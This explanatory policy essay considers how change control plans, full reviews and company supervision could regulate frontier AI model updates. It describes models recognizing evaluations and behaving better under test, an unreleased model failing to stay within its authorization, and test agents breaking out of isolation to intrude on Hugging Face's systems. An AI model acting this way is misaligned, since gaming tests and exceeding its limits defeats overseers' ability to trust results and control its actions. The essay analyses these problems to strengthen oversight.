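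A remedy that worked for multiple-choice questions was to also reward the new model during training for matching the old model's decisions on ordinary prompts. A few hundred to a few thousand samples were then enough to certify that leakage was below 5%, although one of two models lost part of a small gain in medicine. The certified limits add up over a series of updates, so four updates that each changed up to 5% of decisions outside their regions could together change up to 20%. A regulator would therefore want a comparison with the original as well.

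The method does not extend easily to new frontier versions. In open-ended chat, running the same model in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of its answers even without an update, and the method could not certify any update there. A new flagship model is also meant to improve almost everything, so its developer would have to include nearly all inputs in the declared region, and the test would then pass any model.

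A plan for new versions would therefore have to work differently from a device plan. The regulator could set ceilings on harmful behaviour and on the abilities that worry it, and leave the rest to the developer. It would not need to know how much better a model will become at accounting or Swahili. The developer's forecast of the model's abilities would still be useful, because exceeding it would be a sign that the developer did not understand its own training.

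### Would the tests reveal a dangerous version?

Unlike a medical scan, a language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that a model's written reasoning showed it suspected an evaluation more often as training went on, with the rate rising from 2% to 20.6% over one OpenAI training run. They also found evidence that models behaved better when they thought they were being tested.

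If models can recognize tests, a worse new version can look better than the one before it. Suppose, to simplify, that each version behaves well whenever it suspects a test and never suspects one in ordinary use. The old version does something harmful in 2% of difficult situations and recognizes 2% of tests. The new version does harm in 2.4% of those situations, a fifth more often, but recognizes 20.6% of tests.

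| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour in ordinary use | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Tests it recognizes | 2% | 20.6% |
| Harmful behaviour that testers measure | 1.96% | 1.91% |

The new version passes a comparison with the old one, even with a margin of zero. The problem could be worse than it appears, because a model may suspect that it is being tested without writing that down.

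The Ada Lovelace Institute cites the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company installed software that made its cars behave differently during emissions tests, as a warning against one-off checks. A model might also behave differently if it suspected it was being tested. A plan could reduce this problem by building tests from real tasks that users have agreed to share. It could also call for rejecting a set of results if the model mentioned a test too often, and require researchers to look for signs of suspicion in the model's internal activity. None of these measures would show that the model never suspected a test.

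Tests can still find serious faults. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorization. Going by its version number, it was a small update to GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. A plan that covered "later versions of Astra" and tested mainly for hacking skill might have allowed its release, while one that also tested whether the model stayed within its authorization would have blocked it.

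The episode is encouraging, but it shows only that OpenAI's tests found one fault and OpenAI acted on it. Nobody knows what faults the tests missed in the versions that passed.

### Will the developer follow the plan?

Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies usually cooperate with the FDA because they earn most from their newest products. They will need the agency's approval repeatedly, so they have good reason to protect their reputation with it. A frontier developer that releases a version every seven or eight weeks would depend even more on keeping its change control plan.

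The evidence from voluntary policies is less reassuring. ARI, a US advocacy group for AI regulation, accuses all three leading developers of abandoning or sidestepping their own safety promises within the past two years. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to these policies, reproduces Anthropic's log of changes to a compliance framework. On March 2, 2026, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories of systemic risk. It revised its threshold for automated AI research on June 8 and again on July 24. The log gives reasons for each revision, and some may have been improvements. But a device maker that wanted to change a limit in its plan would normally need the FDA's agreement first.

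Legal duties don't guarantee compliance either. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had committed to 85 post-approval studies and had completed 26 of them five years later. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that aircraft companies have sometimes underreported changes to avoid new costs such as retraining pilots.

The regulator should therefore hold the official text of the plan, so that the developer cannot loosen a threshold on its own. The regulator should also receive the test results before each release, which the FDA does not require of device makers.

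### Does the danger begin at release?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated, and OpenAI had not released the model they ran on. METR investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and published its findings in August. A plan that required the model to pass a test before release could not have prevented the attack, because the attack happened during a test.

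AI models and medical products differ greatly in the risks they pose before release. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug that fails its trials usually stays in storage, where it is unlikely to hurt anyone. An unreleased model can act on other computers if its developer connects it to them, and thieves can copy its weights. The developer may also use the model in its own research for months before releasing it to customers.

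Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval earlier, for instance before a large training run. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that developers notify the regulator of such runs and report during training. Either measure would give the regulator earlier warning but wouldn't show whether the developer had properly isolated its test systems at a particular time. Regular supervision of the company is better suited to checking that.

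### Should the regulator approve models or supervise companies?

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to veto the company's next step. The two strengthen each other, because companies test more carefully when a veto depends on the results. They doubt that the conditions for such a system exist for frontier AI. They think the greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the tests and restrictions and the lack of well-established signs that a model could cause a catastrophe.

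They also see a problem with modified models, because a regulator might be fully informed about an original model and never see a version that someone fine-tuned from it. Data about one model version may not apply to the next, whereas thousands of patients who receive the same hip implant can contribute to one record. But they do not think the obstacles are permanent. In 1906 Congress let the federal government inspect drugs and remove bad ones from the market, but therapeutic drugs did not need review before sale until the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that they worked until 1962.

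The Ada Lovelace Institute is more willing to start with approval. It would require approval just before a model becomes widely available and make the developer prove that the model is safe. The regulator would begin with lighter requirements and a lot of disclosure, then set firmer standards as it learned what to look for. One reason for requiring approval is that a fault in a general-purpose model can spread to many other products before the regulators of those products notice it.

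The disagreement is partly about what a regulator can learn without requiring approval before release. Carpenter and Ezell argue that lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, could provide the experience that an approval system needs. They acknowledge that, under this gradual approach, the worst harms might happen before the regulator has learned enough.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than individual models. Their rules would apply to any developer that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computation, much as financial regulators supervise banks whose products change quickly. They argue that a threshold based on a model's training computation will keep missing dangerous models because developers now gain as much from extra reasoning time and new training methods. Training computation is also hard to measure, since it may be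 unclear whether to count failed training runs or the computation used to generate training data.

Their approach would cover matters that a model review does not, such as how the company protects its research secrets and watches for sabotage by its staff. They would allow requirements for individual models, but within rules for the company as a whole. Supervising only the company has a weakness, though, because a well-run company can still release a dangerous model by mistake.

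Researchers have also suggested that developers maintain safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes software that links each claim in the argument to measurements and flags the claims that need another look when those measurements change. For example, if a claim relied on a model scoring below 50% on a hacking test and a new version scored 54%, the software would flag the claim. This would make a plan easier to administer, but it would not help with a danger that the argument left out.

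### Combining a plan with full reviews

The regulator could combine these ideas by supervising the company at all times, carrying out a full review when a model approached a dangerous capability, and letting a plan cover the versions that stayed well below it.

In a full review, the regulator would examine the model with its safeguards in place, in the strongest scaffolding available, and set a threshold for each dangerous ability. The developer would need approval before release.

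Under this plan, the developer could release later versions of an approved model without another full review if they stayed within fixed limits. The developer would file a forecast before training each version and send the regulator the test results at least ten working days before release. If the regulator did not object in that time, the developer could release the version, much as a drug company can go ahead with a moderate change 30 days after reporting it.

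**Company supervision.** Inspectors would check how the company isolates models during testing, protects their weights and uses them internally. These checks would apply whether or not the company planned a release. ARI (2026) also recommends that a federal framework cover models that companies use internally.

The thresholds would determine how often the plan saved time. If they were so low that every flagship reached them, the plan would cover only small updates. If they were too high, a developer could release several much stronger models before anyone outside the company looked at one closely. Measuring each version against the originally reviewed model would prevent a developer from avoiding review by splitting a large gain into small steps.

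### Two versions go through

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's Model 4 has passed a full review. It solves 40% of 400 tasks on a hacking test, and the regulator has decided that 60% would be dangerous without much stronger safeguards. The regulator sets the plan's limit at 50% because customers may get more out of a model than the testers did. The upper 95% bound on each new version's score must stay below that limit. Each version must also show harmful behaviour no more often than Model 4 and mention a test in no more than 5% of its reasoning transcripts.

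| | Model 4.1 | Model 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the hacking test | 42% to 47% | 46% to 50% |
| Score | 45% | 58% |
| Upper 95% bound | 49.1% | 62.1% |
| Transcripts that mention a test | 3% | 12% |
| Result | Release under the plan | Full review |

The company designed Model 4.1 mainly to be better at long documents. The model's score is within the forecast, and the upper bound on that score is just below the limit. The company submits the results, the regulator repeats some of the tests and finds nothing unusual, and the company releases the model after ten working days. With only 200 tasks, the upper bound would have been 50.8% and the model would have needed a full review, so the company had a reason to pay for a larger test.

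Model 4.2 uses a new training method. Halfway through training, it scores 53%, which is above the company's forecast for the finished model. The company has to tell the regulator at once, and inspectors check that the model cannot reach outside systems during the remaining tests. The final score of 58% is under the danger level, but the upper bound on that score is not. The model also recognizes too often that it is being tested for the results on harmful behaviour to be reliable.

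The company keeps selling Model 4.1 while the regulator reviews Model 4.2. After 60 days, the regulator approves the new model on the condition that only vetted customers can use its full hacking abilities and that a stronger filter covers everyone else. It also repeats the tests for harmful behaviour with more realistic tasks.

The regulator then has to decide what to compare the next version with. For hacking, Model 4.2 is the sensible baseline, because its approval covers the new safeguards. For harmful behaviour, the regulator should keep the limits from Model 4, so that a full review does not loosen them.

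The scheme could still fail. If the company had used weak scaffolding for its tests, Model 4.2 might have scored 45% and gone through as a minor update. If the new training method had improved a dangerous capability that nobody was testing, both versions might have passed. The plan should therefore require a full review when a new version uses a substantially new training method, even if all its scores are low.

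### Enough staff, and the right ones

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US firms develop frontier models. If eight firms each released a version every 53 days, the regulator would have to handle about 55 versions a year.

Suppose a full review takes ten people 90 days. Reviewing every version would keep about 14 reviews going at once and occupy 140 people. If only a quarter of the versions needed a full review, three or four reviews would be in progress at a time, and about 35 people could do them. The other 41 versions would each need a shorter check under the plan. If each check took five people two weeks, the checks would add about eight people. Company inspections, legal work and research into better tests would require more people.

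These numbers are small for a regulator. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation has around 700 staff and its Civil Aviation Authority more than 1,000. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Finding people who understand frontier models would be harder than funding their jobs, since most of them work for AI companies or could earn more there. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests funding the regulator mainly through mandatory fees from AI companies, and using independent experts so that it depends less on industry for advice.

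*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) recommends that regulators start with broad principles, closely supervise how developers meet them, and build up expertise before adding more specific rules, which are easier to enforce but go out of date quickly. This approach would suit advance authorization well. The first plans could be short and cover only modest updates, and the regulator could allow larger ones after comparing its forecasts with what several versions actually did.

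### How a plan could become a rubber stamp

A regulator with ten working days, fewer experts than the company and an impatient public might get into the habit of letting every version through. The company could then tell customers that the government had checked a model when an official had only read a summary. This might be worse than having no plan, because people would trust the model more.

Repeating a sample of the company's tests would help the regulator catch false results. Suppose a company runs 100 sets of tests on each version and misreports five of them. A regulator that repeats ten sets chosen at random has about a 42% chance of picking at least one of the false results. If the company does the same for three versions, the chance rises to about 80%. If the penalty were losing the plan, a company that relied on it for every release would be taking a serious risk by misreporting.

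The regulator should also check whether the tests work. It could have a contractor secretly train a harmful behavior into a copy of the model, then ask the company to run its usual tests on that copy. If the company's tests missed the behavior, the regulator would suspend the plan until the company improved the tests. This would be awkward to arrange because the contractor would need access to the weights, but it is one of the few ways to learn how often a test misses harmful behavior.

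In its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA suggests that companies could retest modified devices against benchmarks, and asks how to evaluate an AI system that supervises another, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*. An AI regulator would face the second question almost immediately, because it would need other models to judge most of the test answers.

The regulator could publish a few figures each year, such as how many versions it allowed, how many it rejected, how often its repeated tests gave different results from the developers' tests, and how many planted faults the developers found. It should not publish the test questions, because developers could train on them, even by accident. If the regulator rejected no versions in a year, the reason might be that developers were holding back bad models themselves. The results on planted faults would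 help outsiders judge whether that was so.
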